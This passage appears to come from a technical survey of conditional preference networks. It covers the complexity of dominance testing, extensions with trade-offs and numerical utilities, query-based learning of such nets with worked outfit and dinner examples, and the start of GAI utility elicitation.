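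To find the best outfit, a program follows the arrows through the graph and sets each feature to its best value given its parents. It picks a black jacket and black trousers, and therefore a red shirt. This works because no step can make an outfit worse. Starting from an all-white outfit, the program changes the jacket, then the trousers, then the shirt, and each change is an improvement. It reaches the same outfit from any other starting point, so this outfit dominates all the others. The time needed is proportional to the number of features.

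The method also works when a feature's value is already fixed. If only the white jacket is clean, the program keeps it and chooses black trousers, then a white shirt. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that displays medical records in this way. A physician states how she would like to present six components, such as a CT scan and an X-ray, which together allow 432 layouts. She prefers to hide the scan and show a processed version of the X-ray. If a reader zooms in on part of the scan, the program treats that view as fixed and works through the graph again. It then shows the plain X-ray and adds a summary of the physician's notes.

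Other constraints cause more trouble. Suppose a hire shop will lend the wearer only one black garment. The best outfit is no longer available, and two candidates remain that no available outfit dominates:

- black jacket, white trousers, white shirt
- white jacket, black trousers, white shirt

The only change that improves the first outfit is switching to black trousers. After that, the only improvement is switching to a red shirt, which gives the best outfit. The white jacket never appears in this sequence, because changing a black jacket to a white one is never an improvement. The only change that improves the second outfit is switching to a black jacket, after which the red shirt again completes the best outfit. No chain of improvements leads from either outfit to the other, so they are incomparable.

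The tables don't determine which outfit is preferred in four of the 28 pairs. In each of these four, one outfit has a black jacket and white trousers, and the other has a white jacket and black trousers.

### Why comparing two alternatives is hard

Finding the best outfit takes one pass through the graph, but checking whether one alternative dominates another can require a search. Take two of the three-course dinners:

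- meat, fish soup, red wine
- fish, fish soup, white wine

The meat dinner dominates the fish dinner. Both have the same soup, but changing the wine from white to red is an improvement only with vegetable soup. The proof therefore has to change the soup to vegetable, the wine to red, the main course to meat and finally the soup back to fish. A program that begins by changing the main course to meat reaches the best dinner, which no further change can improve.

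This resembles planning, which means finding a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. Each row of a table acts as an action that a program may take only when the parents have the right values. The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. The results below are for yes-or-no features and, except for the last row, come from Boutilier and colleagues. The results for polytrees assume a fixed limit on the number of parents.

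| Graph | Checking dominance |
|---|---|
| Tree: each feature has at most one parent | Time grows with the square of the number of features |
| Polytree: no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows | Polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic graph | NP-hard |
| Any graph, including cyclic ones | PSPACE-complete |

The graph for the three-course dinner is a tree, and the graph for the evening dress is a polytree. If the wearer also chooses shoes to go with the jacket and trousers, the graph is no longer a polytree, because jacket, shirt, trousers and shoes form a loop when we ignore the direction of the arrows. Such graphs belong in the third row.

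Boutilier and colleagues left open exactly how hard dominance is for acyclic graphs in general. With no limit on the number of parents, even the shortest chain of improvements can be exponentially long, so writing down the proof may be impractical. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) proves the result in the last row by translating planning problems into nets. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete ones.

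A shop listing its products for a customer can often avoid the problem, because it only needs an order in which no product appears below one that it dominates. Boutilier and colleagues show that such an order is easy to find for acyclic nets. The program looks for features on which two alternatives differ while agreeing on every feature further up the graph. If one alternative has the better value at such a feature, the other cannot dominate it. The main course is such a feature for the one incomparable pair of three-course dinners, so the program can put the meat dinner first. This order is consistent with what the diner said, but she may still prefer the other dinner. Sorting m alternatives with n features this way takes time proportional to n × m².

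### Cycles and ties

An acyclic net is always consistent, meaning that at least one ranking agrees with all its tables. We can prove this by building such a ranking. We pick a feature with no parents, put all alternatives with its best value above all those with its second-best value, and so on, then repeat within each group for the remaining features.

A cyclic net may be inconsistent. Suppose the wearer wants trousers that match his jacket but a jacket that contrasts with his trousers. If both are black, changing to a white jacket improves the contrast. White trousers then improve the match, a black jacket improves the contrast, and black trousers improve the match again. These changes lead back to the original outfit, so the net implies that the outfit is better than itself. Goldsmith and colleagues show that checking a net for this kind of inconsistency is also PSPACE-complete.

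Some cyclic nets, though, produce preferences that contain no cycle. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and meat with red wine, and likewise for white wine and fish. Each feature is a parent of the other, so the net is cyclic. But both matching dinners are better than both mismatched ones, so the preferences have no cycle. No acyclic net produces the same preferences.

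Boutilier and colleagues found it difficult to think of natural cyclic nets, because a cycle implies that its features are equally important, which is unusual. They also point out that a designer can remove a cycle by merging its features into one. Merging the wine and the main course would give a single feature with four values, but its table would need a complete ranking. The diner would have to rank the two matching dinners or call them equally good, whereas the cyclic net leaves them incomparable. Merging larger groups also makes the tables grow quickly. The wine example seems natural enough that a designer should expect some cycles, even if most nets don't need them.

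Ties cause a similar problem. Suppose a diner doesn't mind which soup she has, but still wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. If she records her indifference in the soup table, she gets

fish, white ≻ fish, red ∼ vegetable, red ≻ vegetable, white ∼ fish, white

and fish soup with white wine is better than itself. On the *ceteris paribus* reading, a tie between the soups means that changing the soup never matters, whatever the wine. She only meant that she has no favourite soup when each comes with the right wine. Boutilier and colleagues suggest allowing a tie between two values only if the preferences over the feature's children are the same for both.

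Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2003), in *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, suggest tolerating some inconsistency. A program can ignore a circle of preferences if there is an alternative that nothing dominates, because it can still recommend that one. Deciding whether such an alternative exists is NP-complete for conditional statements in general, but takes polynomial time if the graph is acyclic and the number of parents has a fixed limit.

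### Adding importance and numbers

The wearer at the hire shop must give up either the black jacket or the black trousers. The tables cannot express which he would rather give up, because each row compares alternatives that differ in one feature and these outfits differ in two. A program can compare such outfits only through a chain of single changes, each an improvement. Any two-change route between these outfits passes through an outfit with two black garments or one with two white garments. The first is better than both candidates and the second is worse than both, so each route includes a change for the worse.

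TCP-nets, or CP-nets with trade-offs, let a person say that the jacket matters more than the trousers. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2006) adds two kinds of link to the graph. An arrow between two features means that one is always more important than the other. An undirected link has a table showing which one matters more under different conditions. For example, the jacket might matter more at a seated dinner and the trousers more at a dance.

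If the jacket always matters more, the black jacket with white trousers is better than the white jacket with black trousers when the shirts are the same. This settles three of the four open pairs. The remaining one is

- black jacket, white trousers, red shirt
- white jacket, black trousers, white shirt

where the first outfit has the wrong trousers and the wrong shirt, and the second only has the wrong jacket. A statement about the jacket and trousers doesn't determine whether the jacket also outweighs the shirt.

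CP-theories, which Nic Wilson developed from 2004 onwards, allow stronger statements, which can name features that may vary freely. The wearer can say "I prefer a black jacket to a white one, whatever the trousers and shirt". Adding this to his other statements ranks all eight outfits, and in the last unranked pair, the outfit with the black jacket is now preferred. But the statement also ranks the worst outfit with a black jacket above the best outfit with a white one, so the wearer should make it only if he means that.

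Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, use a general form that covers all of these statements and also allows direct comparisons of several features at once. Their example is a holiday with a choice of leaving now or next month, three cities, and travel by plane or car. Five statements describe the traveller's preferences over the 12 possible trips:

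- She would rather leave now, whatever the city and means of travel.
- All else being equal, she prefers city 3 to city 1 and city 1 to city 2.
- If she leaves now, she prefers to fly.
- If she leaves now, she would rather fly to city 1 than drive to city 3.
- If she leaves later, she prefers to drive, whatever the city.

The fourth statement is a trade-off that no CP-net can express. Even these five statements leave some pairs of trips incomparable, such as flying to city 2 now and driving to city 1 now.

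A lexicographic preference tree represents the same preferences in a form that makes comparison quick. The most important feature is at the top, here the time of departure, with "now" ranked above "later". If she leaves later, the next feature is the means of travel, followed by the city. If she leaves now, a single node ranks combinations of city and means of travel. To compare two trips, a program goes down from the top until it reaches a node where they differ, and prefers the trip ranked higher there. Features further down have no effect, so, as with ranked goals, they can't compensate for a worse value higher up. A designer can allow trade-offs between particular features by putting them in the same node, but that node then has to rank their combinations.

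*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001) keeps the graph of a CP-net but replaces each ranking with utilities. The value of an alternative in a UCP-net is the sum of one number per feature, and each number depends on the values of the feature's parents. Suppose a black jacket is worth 5 points, black trousers are worth 4, and the right shirt for the combination is worth 2. The best outfit scores 11. Of the two candidates at the hire shop, the one with the black jacket scores 7 and the one with the white jacket scores 6. The importance statement did not rank the black jacket with the wrong trousers and shirt against the white jacket with everything else right. The UCP-net ranks the white jacket higher, by 6 to 5, because the two smaller faults together outweigh the larger one, whereas Wilson's language ranks the black jacket higher.

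The numbers must still be consistent with the *ceteris paribus* preferences. If the right shirt were worth 5 points, the outfit with a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt would score 10. Changing the trousers to black would gain 4 points but lose 5 for the shirt, leaving a score of 9. That contradicts the wearer's statement that he prefers black trousers whatever else he wears. A feature's utility must therefore outweigh any loss that changing it can cause among its children.

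Once the numbers are in place, comparing two alternatives takes only addition. But whoever supplies them faces the same difficulty the employer had with weights. A program can instead generate numbers that agree with an existing CP-net. Domshlak and colleagues note that for UCP-nets this takes time exponential in the number of children a feature has. They propose two approximations based on weighted constraints, which preserve every strict preference in an acyclic net and allow quick comparisons. Any such scoring also ranks or ties alternatives that the CP-net leaves incomparable, so a system that uses it should record which comparisons came from the person and which from the choice of numbers.

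### What each language costs

Fargier and Mengin compare these languages, except the numerical ones, using the tests that Coste-Marquis and colleagues applied to goal bases. "Easy" and "hard" mean the same in this table as they did for goal bases. The entry for comparisons in polytree nets applies to yes-or-no features.

| Language | Comparing two alternatives | Finding the best alternative | Checking whether two expressions mean the same |
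|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statements without restrictions | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Acyclic CP-nets | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Polytree CP-nets | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Lexicographic preference trees | Easy | Easy | Hard |

Polytree nets do well on all three tasks because they can express so few preferences. Even cyclic CP-nets cannot express every ranking. Goldsmith and colleagues report that acyclic nets with yes-or-no features are compatible with only an exponentially small share of all strict rankings.

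Single-feature statements cannot express some ordinary preferences. Suppose someone choosing a jacket and trousers cares first about matching colours and then prefers black, especially for the jacket. From best to worst, the order is: both black, both white, black jacket with white trousers, white jacket with black trousers. Fargier and Mengin show that no set of statements that each compare values of one feature produces this order, even if other features may vary freely. TCP-nets cannot express it either, because they translate into such statements. Unrestricted conditional statements can express any preorder, and so can lexicographic trees whose nodes may contain any number of features. In the extreme case, though, a tree has a single node that ranks every alternative, which is no more compact than a full list.

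The languages also differ in how long a description they need for the same preferences. Suppose a feature's preferred value is "yes" if 20 other features all have their preferred values, and "no" otherwise. Separate conditional statements can express this in 41 lines: one for the preferred value of each of the 20 features, one for the case where all 20 have their preferred values, and one for each feature that might not. A CP-net needs a row for every combination of the 20 parents' values, which is 1,048,576 rows. Free features shorten descriptions even more. With them, a single statement can express that one feature matters more than n others, whatever their values. Without them, this takes 3ⁿ statements, or 59,049 for ten other features.

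As a compromise, Fargier and Mengin consider sets of statements that agree with at least one complete lexicographic tree whose nodes each contain a limited number of features. For any such set, a program can sort a list of alternatives quickly, even when checking dominance is hard. But it is also hard to test whether a set of statements has this property, and the tree that proves it may have exponentially many branches. Acyclic CP-nets always have the property, because the ranking constructed in the consistency proof is lexicographic.

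*Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) considers only lexicographic rankings, which compare two options by the most important feature on which they differ. Standard dominance accepts a comparison only if it holds in every ranking that agrees with the person's statements, so considering fewer rankings allows more comparisons to be inferred. For fairly expressive languages, this inference takes polynomial time, and experiments confirmed that it is fast. The extra conclusions depend on the assumption that the person decides lexicographically. That assumption would give the wrong answer about the white jacket for the wearer who scores outfits by points.

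Finding the best compromise between several people's nets takes exponential time under a standard measure of how well a net represents the group. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) shows that a very simple method comes within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum for a class of nets that includes all trees. Trees are therefore easier to combine approximately as well as to reason with, which gives designers another reason to accept their limits.

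An arrow in a CP-net means that the preference over one feature depends on another feature, for whatever reason. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) instead starts from a graph of causes and effects and derives the independencies a person's values should have to fit that causal information. Fixing a feature's parents in a CP-net makes the preference over that feature independent of everything else, but in the causal graph one fixes a variable's children instead. A designer who knows how the features affect one another therefore cannot simply copy the causal arrows into a CP-net, and still has to ask the person what her preferences depend on.

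## Learning a conditional preference network by asking questions

The evening-dress network from Boutilier and colleagues has six rows in its tables. A program could fill them in with six questions if it already knew that the shirt depends on the jacket and the trousers, but it usually doesn't. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, point out that the difficulty in eliciting a CP-net is finding the arrows. A recommender system may describe its products with thousands of features, of which only a few affect the user's preferences.

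Most of the methods below ask only about swaps. A swap question about the shirt describes the rest of the outfit, called the context, and asks whether the wearer would prefer a red or a white shirt with it. Swap questions are enough because the preferences over swaps determine everything else in a CP-net. They are also easier for people to answer. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, give the example of a buyer comparing two laptops. The buyer may struggle to choose if each laptop has a nice feature that the other lacks, but can probably choose if they differ in only one feature.

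### When each feature has at most one parent

If a program knows that every feature is a yes-or-no choice with at most one parent, it can test each feature in just two contexts, giving every other feature opposite values in the two. Whichever feature is the parent, its value differs between the contexts, so the two answers cover both rows of the table. If the answers agree, the feature has no parent.

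If the answers differ, the feature has a parent, and the program finds it by binary search. It starts from the first context and changes half of the other features to their values in the second. If the preference reverses, the parent is among the changed features; otherwise, it is among the rest. Each question halves the number of candidates.

For example, in the three-course dinner, the diner prefers meat to fish, her choice of soup depends on the main course, and her choice of wine depends on the soup.

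1. **Wine.** She prefers white wine with meat and fish soup, and red wine with fish and vegetable soup. The answers differ, so the program changes only the main course in the first context. With fish and fish soup she still prefers white, so the parent must be the soup.
2. **Soup.** She prefers fish soup with meat and white wine, and vegetable soup with fish and red wine. With fish and white wine she prefers vegetable soup, so the parent is the main course.
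3. **Main course.** She prefers meat both with fish soup and white wine and with vegetable soup and red wine, so the main course has no parent.

This takes eight questions out of a possible 12. In general, Alanazi and colleagues' algorithm needs at most 2n + e log₂ n questions for n yes-or-no features and e arrows, with the logarithm rounded up. For ten features and nine arrows, that is at most 56 questions, while there are 5,120 possible swaps.

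The same method fails on the evening dress example. The wearer prefers a red shirt with a black jacket and black trousers, and also with a white jacket and white trousers, because changing both the jacket and the trousers reverses his preference twice. The program would therefore conclude that the shirt has no parents and recommend a red one with every outfit. Starting from a black jacket and white trousers also fails, because he prefers a white shirt both with that combination and with its opposite, a white jacket and black trousers.

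He prefers a red shirt with a black jacket and black trousers. If he changes only the jacket or only the trousers to white, he prefers a white shirt instead, so both garments are parents of the shirt.

### Allowing several parents

Trying every context would always find the parents, but with ten yes-or-no features there are 512 contexts for each feature. Alanazi and colleagues reduce this number by assuming a limit k on the number of parents. They choose a set of contexts, called a universal set, in which any k of the other features appear in all 2ᵏ combinations of their values. For ten features with at most two parents each, six contexts are enough.

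As a small example, suppose the wearer also chooses between a trench coat and a parka. He always prefers the trench coat, and the coat doesn't affect his other preferences. The program doesn't know this, but it does know that no feature has more than two parents. For the shirt, it can begin with these four contexts:

| Jacket | Trousers | Coat | Preferred shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Trench | Red |
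| White | Black | Parka | White |
| Black | White | Parka | White |
| White | White | Trench | Red |

Any two of the three garments appear in all four combinations, so four identical answers would have shown that the shirt has no parents. The actual answers are misleading, though. He prefers red exactly when he wears the trench coat, as if the shirt depended only on the coat. The program continues as follows:

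1. It takes two contexts with different answers, here the first two rows. These differ in the jacket and the coat.
2. It searches for a parent between them by changing only the jacket in the first row. With a white jacket, black trousers and a trench coat, he prefers a white shirt, so the jacket is a parent.
3. It splits the original answers by the colour of the jacket. The two answers with a black jacket differ, so there must be another parent.
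4. It searches again, changing only the trousers in the first row. He prefers a white shirt, so the trousers are a parent.
5. It stops, because it has found two parents and the original answers cover all four rows of the shirt's table.

The program needs six questions for the shirt. It needs only four for each of the other three garments, because all four answers agree. In total, it asks about 18 of the 32 possible swaps. It rules out the coat as a parent of the shirt only because of the limit of two parents. If the shirt had a third parent, the program could miss it without any sign of an error.

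For n features with at most k parents each, the number of questions grows roughly as n × 2ᵏ × log n when k is small, plus up to log n for each arrow. It therefore rises much faster with extra parents than with extra features. Ten features with at most two parents each need at most 128 questions. But with 800 features, even one question per feature is more than most people would answer.

### Learning from corrections

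Koriche and Zanuttini reduce the number of questions further by combining membership queries with equivalence queries, which ask for a counterexample to the program's current net. In their example, Susan comes home late and has to dress quickly for a ceremony. Her domestic robot lays out the best available outfit according to its current net. If she doesn't like it, she changes one garment, and the robot may ask her a few questions the next morning.

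The robot's options are a coat, a hat, a jacket, trousers, a shirt and shoes. Susan cares only about the jacket, trousers and shirt, and the evening-dress network describes her preferences. So far, the robot knows only that she prefers a black jacket.

1. The white trousers are dirty, so the robot lays out a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt. Susan changes to a red shirt. The robot has no row that covers this case, so it adds "red ≻ white" with no condition and stores the outfit she wore.
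2. On another evening the black trousers are dirty, and the robot lays out a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. Susan changes to a white shirt, which contradicts the row. The row must therefore be missing a parent.
3. The next morning, the robot searches between the stored outfit and the new one. Two questions are enough to identify the trousers as a parent.
4. The robot adds the colour of the trousers to the condition of each row. It now has "red with black trousers" and "white with white trousers".

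The net is still wrong, because the shirt also depends on the jacket. But the robot always picks the black jacket when it is clean, so Susan has no reason to correct this mistake until the black jacket is dirty. Her next correction will then contradict a row and start another search.

If the target net has r rows and e arrows, this algorithm needs at most r + e + 1 equivalence queries and e log₂ n membership queries, again with the logarithm rounded up. The evening-dress network has six rows and two arrows, so the limits are nine equivalence queries and six membership queries. With 1,000 features, of which the same three matter, they are nine and 20. Membership queries alone cannot stay within such limits when some features may not matter, because the program has to ask about every feature to find out which ones do, whereas with corrections a feature that Susan doesn't care about never comes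 up.

Koriche and Zanuttini also have a method for nets with at most one parent per feature, in which a correction can change several features at once. Suppose Susan is choosing a flight to a conference, and the robot lists a night flight in economy class above a day flight in business class. She books the day flight. The robot doesn't know whether the time or the class led to her choice, so it works out the table for each. It learns from four questions about class that class has a parent, and from three more that the parent is the time of the flight. From seven similar questions, it learns that her preferred time depends on the day of departure. The robot then has two complete tables, after one booking and 14 questions.

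A program cannot learn efficiently from corrections alone, without membership queries, even if every counterexample is a swap. To prove this, Koriche and Zanuttini imagine a user who always gives the least helpful correction. Suppose there are 1,024 yes-or-no features. The user wants one of them, a tie, only if ten of the others are all "yes", and the program has to discover which ten.

If the program guesses that she never wants a tie, she can reply that she does want one when every feature is "yes". This is true whichever ten features matter, so it rules out nothing. If the program guesses that she wants a tie whenever 20 particular features are "yes", she can reply that she doesn't want one when only those 20 are "yes". This rules out only the sets of ten that lie entirely within the 20, which are fewer than one in 10¹⁸ of the possible sets. No polynomial number of such corrections is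 guaranteed to identify the net. If the program can also ask membership queries, it needs at most 100 comparisons and 1,045 equivalence queries. Most of the equivalence queries are needed because the tie's table has 1,024 rows.

Separate conditional statements would avoid such a large table, but Koriche and Zanuttini show that learning compact tables efficiently is at least as hard as learning formulas made of "and" conditions joined by "or". When they wrote, it was a long-standing open question whether membership and equivalence queries are enough to learn such formulas efficiently.

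Alanazi and colleagues doubt that people can answer equivalence queries. In the practical uses they know of, a program answers them, for example by checking a guess about how another piece of software behaves. A shopper can't be expected to read a CP-net and find the mistake in it. Koriche and Zanuttini don't ask Susan to read one, because her corrections serve as counterexamples. But her corrections can only reveal mistakes that affect the outfits on offer, while the guarantee assumes that the learner gets a counterexample whenever any part of the net is wrong. The robot may therefore choose outfits well for months while its net is still wrong about white jackets.

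### How many questions any method needs

To judge whether an algorithm asks too many questions, we need to know how few could be enough. Researchers measure how hard a class of nets is to learn by its VC dimension and its teaching dimension.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every combination of answers fits some net in the class. With a soup and a wine, there are four swaps: the choice of soup with white wine or with red, and the choice of wine with fish soup or with vegetable soup. Any combination of answers to the first three fits some acyclic net. But some combinations of all four would make the preferred soup depend on the wine and the preferred wine depend on the soup, which an acyclic net cannot represent, so the VC dimension is three.

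Alanazi and colleagues prove that acyclic nets over n yes-or-no features, with no limit on parents, have a VC dimension of exactly 2ⁿ − 1. It can't be higher, because any 2ⁿ different swaps among the 2ⁿ alternatives contain a closed loop. Some combination of answers would then make each alternative in the loop better than the next, and the last better than the first.

If each feature has at most k parents, the VC dimension is at least

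(n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1

which is the largest number of rows such a net can have. The preference in each row can go either way, whatever the other rows contain. With ten features and at most two parents each, the first feature in the graph has one row, the second has two, and the other eight have four each, for a total of 35. Koriche and Zanuttini had published a different lower bound, which Alanazi and colleagues show to be incorrect unless k is much smaller than n.

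Any method that uses membership and equivalence queries needs, in the worst case, at least log₂(4/3) (about 0.415) times the VC dimension in queries. For ten features with no limit on the number of parents per feature, that is at least 425 queries.

A teacher who already knows the net can identify it for a learner by showing answered comparisons that rule out every other net in the class. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of comparisons that is enough for the net that is hardest to teach. A program that asks membership queries must also rule out every other net, so no method that uses only these queries is guaranteed to need fewer.

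For the original evening dress example with three garments, eight comparisons are enough. Four, one for each combination of jacket and trousers, give the preferred shirt and show that both garments are parents of the shirt. Because the net is acyclic, neither can depend on the shirt. The teacher still has to show that the jacket and trousers don't depend on each other, which takes two comparisons for each garment.

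A net with no arrows is simpler but harder to teach. The teacher has to rule out every possible parent of every garment, which takes all 12 swaps.

The results for ten yes-or-no features are:

| Parents per feature | VC dimension | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| At most one | At least 19 | 20 |
| At most two | At least 35 | At most 77 |
| No limit | 1,023 | 5,120 |

A program that asks only about swaps may have to ask about all 5,120 of them if there is no limit on parents. If each feature has at most one parent, 56 questions are enough. That is less than three times the minimum of 20, and the extra questions are used to find the parents. Most of the saving therefore comes from assuming that preferences have few dependencies, and a better algorithm could reduce the number of questions only a little further.

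### Fitting a net to past choices

A shop may have a record of a customer's choices but no chance to ask questions. *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou, 2009) proves that learning a CP-net from such a record is intractable, even under several simplifying assumptions. According to Alanazi and colleagues, the problem is already intractable with two parents per feature and alternatives that differ in only two features. In that case, even checking whether a given net agrees with the record is NP-hard, because the program must test dominance between alternatives that are not swaps.

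Some special cases are easier. Jérôme Lang and Jérôme Mengin showed in 2009 that a program can quickly find a net without arrows that fits a set of comparisons, if such a net exists. For nets with arrows, Dimopoulos and colleagues give an algorithm that works under certain assumptions about the comparisons. Records that contain only swaps meet these assumptions if the net is acyclic and has no missing rows. Koriche and Zanuttini report that the algorithm's running time grows as nᵏ, so it is practical only when features have few parents.

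This algorithm is "probably approximately correct". With enough randomly drawn comparisons, it is very likely to find a net that predicts most new comparisons from the same source. This guarantee is weaker than that of exact learning. If the wearer almost never considers a white jacket, a net can be wrong about white jackets and still predict nearly all his choices.

Michael and Papageorgiou later tested this algorithm in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, which they describe as the first empirical study of a method for learning CP-nets. They also introduced a faster way to reason with the nets the algorithm produces.

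Another approach, a heuristic method that Guerin and colleagues proposed in 2013, learns an approximate net by asking questions. As Alanazi and colleagues describe it, the program may ask about any two alternatives, including ones that differ in many features, and the user can answer that neither is better. This allows a wider choice of questions, but the program isn't guaranteed to find the exact net.

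### Missing and mistaken answers

The bounds on exact learning given so far assume that every answer is correct, but real users skip questions, misread them, or get annoyed and answer carelessly. Koriche and Zanuttini, and Alanazi and colleagues, prove these bounds but report no experiments with people or simulated answers.

Alanazi and colleagues study two kinds of imperfect user, one who sometimes answers "I don't know" and one who sometimes gives the wrong answer. Both give the same answer if asked the same question again, so repeating a question doesn't help. They assume an adversary chooses in advance which questions the user will fail to answer correctly.

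Exact learning is impossible if the opponent can spoil 2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ answers, because those answers can be all the evidence for one row of a table. With ten features and at most one parent each, spoiling 256 of the 5,120 answers is enough. With no limit on parents, spoiling one answer is enough, because some rows affect only one swap.

Learning is still possible if the bad answers are spread out. To check an answer about one feature, the program asks the same question in the n − 1 contexts that each differ from the original in one other feature, and takes the majority answer. At most k of these changes affect a parent, so the true answer stays the same in the rest. With ten features and at most one parent each, the program asks in nine contexts. The majority is reliable if at most six of the nine answers are missing, or if at most two are wrong.

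In this case, checking raises the maximum number of questions ninefold, from 56 to 504. Checking also needs many more features than parents. Susan's shirt has only five neighbouring contexts. Two of them change the jacket or the trousers and so reverse her preference, leaving a majority of three to two that one wrong answer can overturn.

Other methods handle inconsistent answers without aiming for exact learning against an opponent. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* describes a systematic search for parents that allows for contradictions, and reports tests on synthetic and real datasets. Alanazi and colleagues summarise a related online method, in which Labernia and colleagues learn one net for a whole group and treat each member's departures from it as noise. Labernia and colleagues prove that the result is close to the group's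 net and test the method with random errors. These departures may be real preferences that the group's net leaves out, whereas with a single user they would be mistakes to correct.

A user may also express no preference between two alternatives. A program can allow for this by asking each question in both directions, "Is red better than white?" and "Is white better than red?", and leaving the row empty if both answers are no. This doubles the number of questions. Alanazi and colleagues give the example of a film viewer who prefers one actor to another in comedies but considers them equally good in other genres. An empty row means that the two actors are incomparable, so to record a tie the program would have to ask her whether they are equally good. Koriche and Zanuttini leave open the problem of how to learn nets that include indifference, partly because ties can cause inconsistencies.

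## Eliciting numerical utilities until a choice is safe

A CP-net can rank one outfit above another without showing how much better it is. A program that has the full ranking of the available alternatives can pick the best one without that information. But a program that stops asking early may recommend something that isn't the best, and then it matters how much worse the recommendation is. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, argue that nobody can tell how good such a recommendation is without some numerical utilities. They therefore narrow down the utilities only as far as the choice requires.

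### Splitting a utility function into overlapping terms

Generalised additive independence, or GAI, is a compromise between a full table of utilities and a sum with one number per option. The utility is still a sum, but each term covers a small group of features, and the groups may overlap. Gonzales and Perny (2005), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, describe a diner whose choices of starter and wine both depend on the main course, while her choice of dessert depends on nothing else:

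u(meal) = u₁(starter, main course) + u₂(main course, wine) + u₃(dessert)

With six options per course, this takes 36 + 36 + 6 = 78 numbers, compared with 24 for the simple sum and 1,296 for the table. Weighted goals and UCP-nets are also sums of this kind. GAI can represent any utility function, because a single term can cover every feature. But it saves work only when each term covers few features, and Gonzales and Perny think it unreasonable in practice to elicit terms with more than three.

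Peter Fishburn, who introduced the model in the 1960s, used lotteries to work out when such a sum exists. Suppose one lottery gives an equal chance of fish with white wine or meat with red, and another gives an equal chance of fish with red wine or meat with white. Both give the same chance of each main course and each wine, so a sum with one number per option would make the diner indifferent between them. But if she wants the wine to match the food, she will prefer the first. GAI requires indifference only when two lotteries give the same probability to every combination within each group. Fishburn proved that the utility function splits into terms for those groups exactly when the diner is indifferent in all such cases.

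*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) points out that the individual terms have no fixed meaning, because value can move between them through a shared feature. Suppose soup with fish scores 10 in the first term and soup with meat scores 5. A designer could subtract 5 from every fish entry in the first term and add 5 to every fish entry in the second, then do the reverse for meat. Soup with fish would now score 5 and soup with meat 10, but every complete meal would keep the same utility. As with the employer's weights, the program therefore can't just ask for each number.

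Complete meals do have definite utilities, so the solution is to tie the terms to a reference meal. If the reference is soup, fish and white wine, with the dessert fixed, then

u(salad, meat, red) = u(salad, meat, white) + u(soup, meat, red) − u(soup, meat, white)

The last term is there because the first two both include the value of having meat.

### Gambles as questions

The classic way to measure a utility is a standard gamble. The program offers the diner a choice between a particular meal for certain and a lottery that gives the best possible meal with probability p and the worst possible meal otherwise. It raises p if she takes the meal and lowers p if she takes the lottery, repeating until she is indifferent. If the best meal has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the meal's utility is the final value of p. This assumes that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

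Gonzales and Perny use such gambles to determine the terms one at a time. The two lottery prizes don't have to be the best and worst meals. The designer can assign a value of 0 to the reference meal and 1 to the same meal with salad instead of soup. The designer can also set the first term to 0 for every meal with soup by moving any value it had for those meals into the second term.

1. The program asks about soup, meat and white wine. If the gambles give this meal a utility of 0.4, the second term for meat with white wine is 0.4, because the first term is 0.
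2. It asks about salad, meat and white wine. If this meal is worth 0.7, the first term for salad with meat is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Salad therefore adds 1 to a meal with fish but only 0.3 to a meal with meat.
3. It asks about soup, meat and red wine, which gives the second term for meat with red wine directly.

Only a few courses change from one question to the next, but the diner still has to consider complete meals. Considering every feature at once is impractical for a rental car with 26 features, since people have trouble comparing alternatives on more than five or six.

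Braziunas and Boutilier's local questions avoid most of this. To ask about a group of features, the program fixes only the other features that share a term with one in the group. For the starter and main course, it fixes the wine at its reference value. It can then ask whether the diner would prefer salad with meat or a gamble between her best and worst combinations of starter and main course, with the same dessert either way. Braziunas and Boutilier prove that her answer doesn't depend on which dessert it is.

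Local questions put each group on its own scale from 0 to 1, so the best dessert and the best combination of starter and main course both score 1, even if she cares much less about dessert. To make the scales comparable, the program also needs the utilities of two complete alternatives per group, which have the best and worst values for that group and reference values everywhere else. For the three linked courses, the result is

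u = λ₁ v₁(starter, main course) + λ₂ [v₂(main course, wine) − v₂(main course, white)] + constant

where v₁ and v₂ are the local scores, and each λ is the difference in utility between the group's two complete alternatives. With m groups, this takes at most 2m global values, as many as a plain sum over m features would need. The car-rental model has 13 groups and 378 utility parameters, so at most 26 global values are necessary.

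Few people can name the exact probability at which they become indifferent. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, replace that task with four kinds of yes-or-no question:

- A local bound query offers a partial alternative, such as salad with meat, against a gamble with a stated probability. The answer puts a limit on one local score.
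- A local comparison query offers two partial alternatives from the same group.
- An anchor bound query offers a complete alternative used for scaling against a gamble between the best and worst alternatives overall.
- An anchor comparison query offers two of the complete alternatives used for scaling.

### Regret under uncertain utilities

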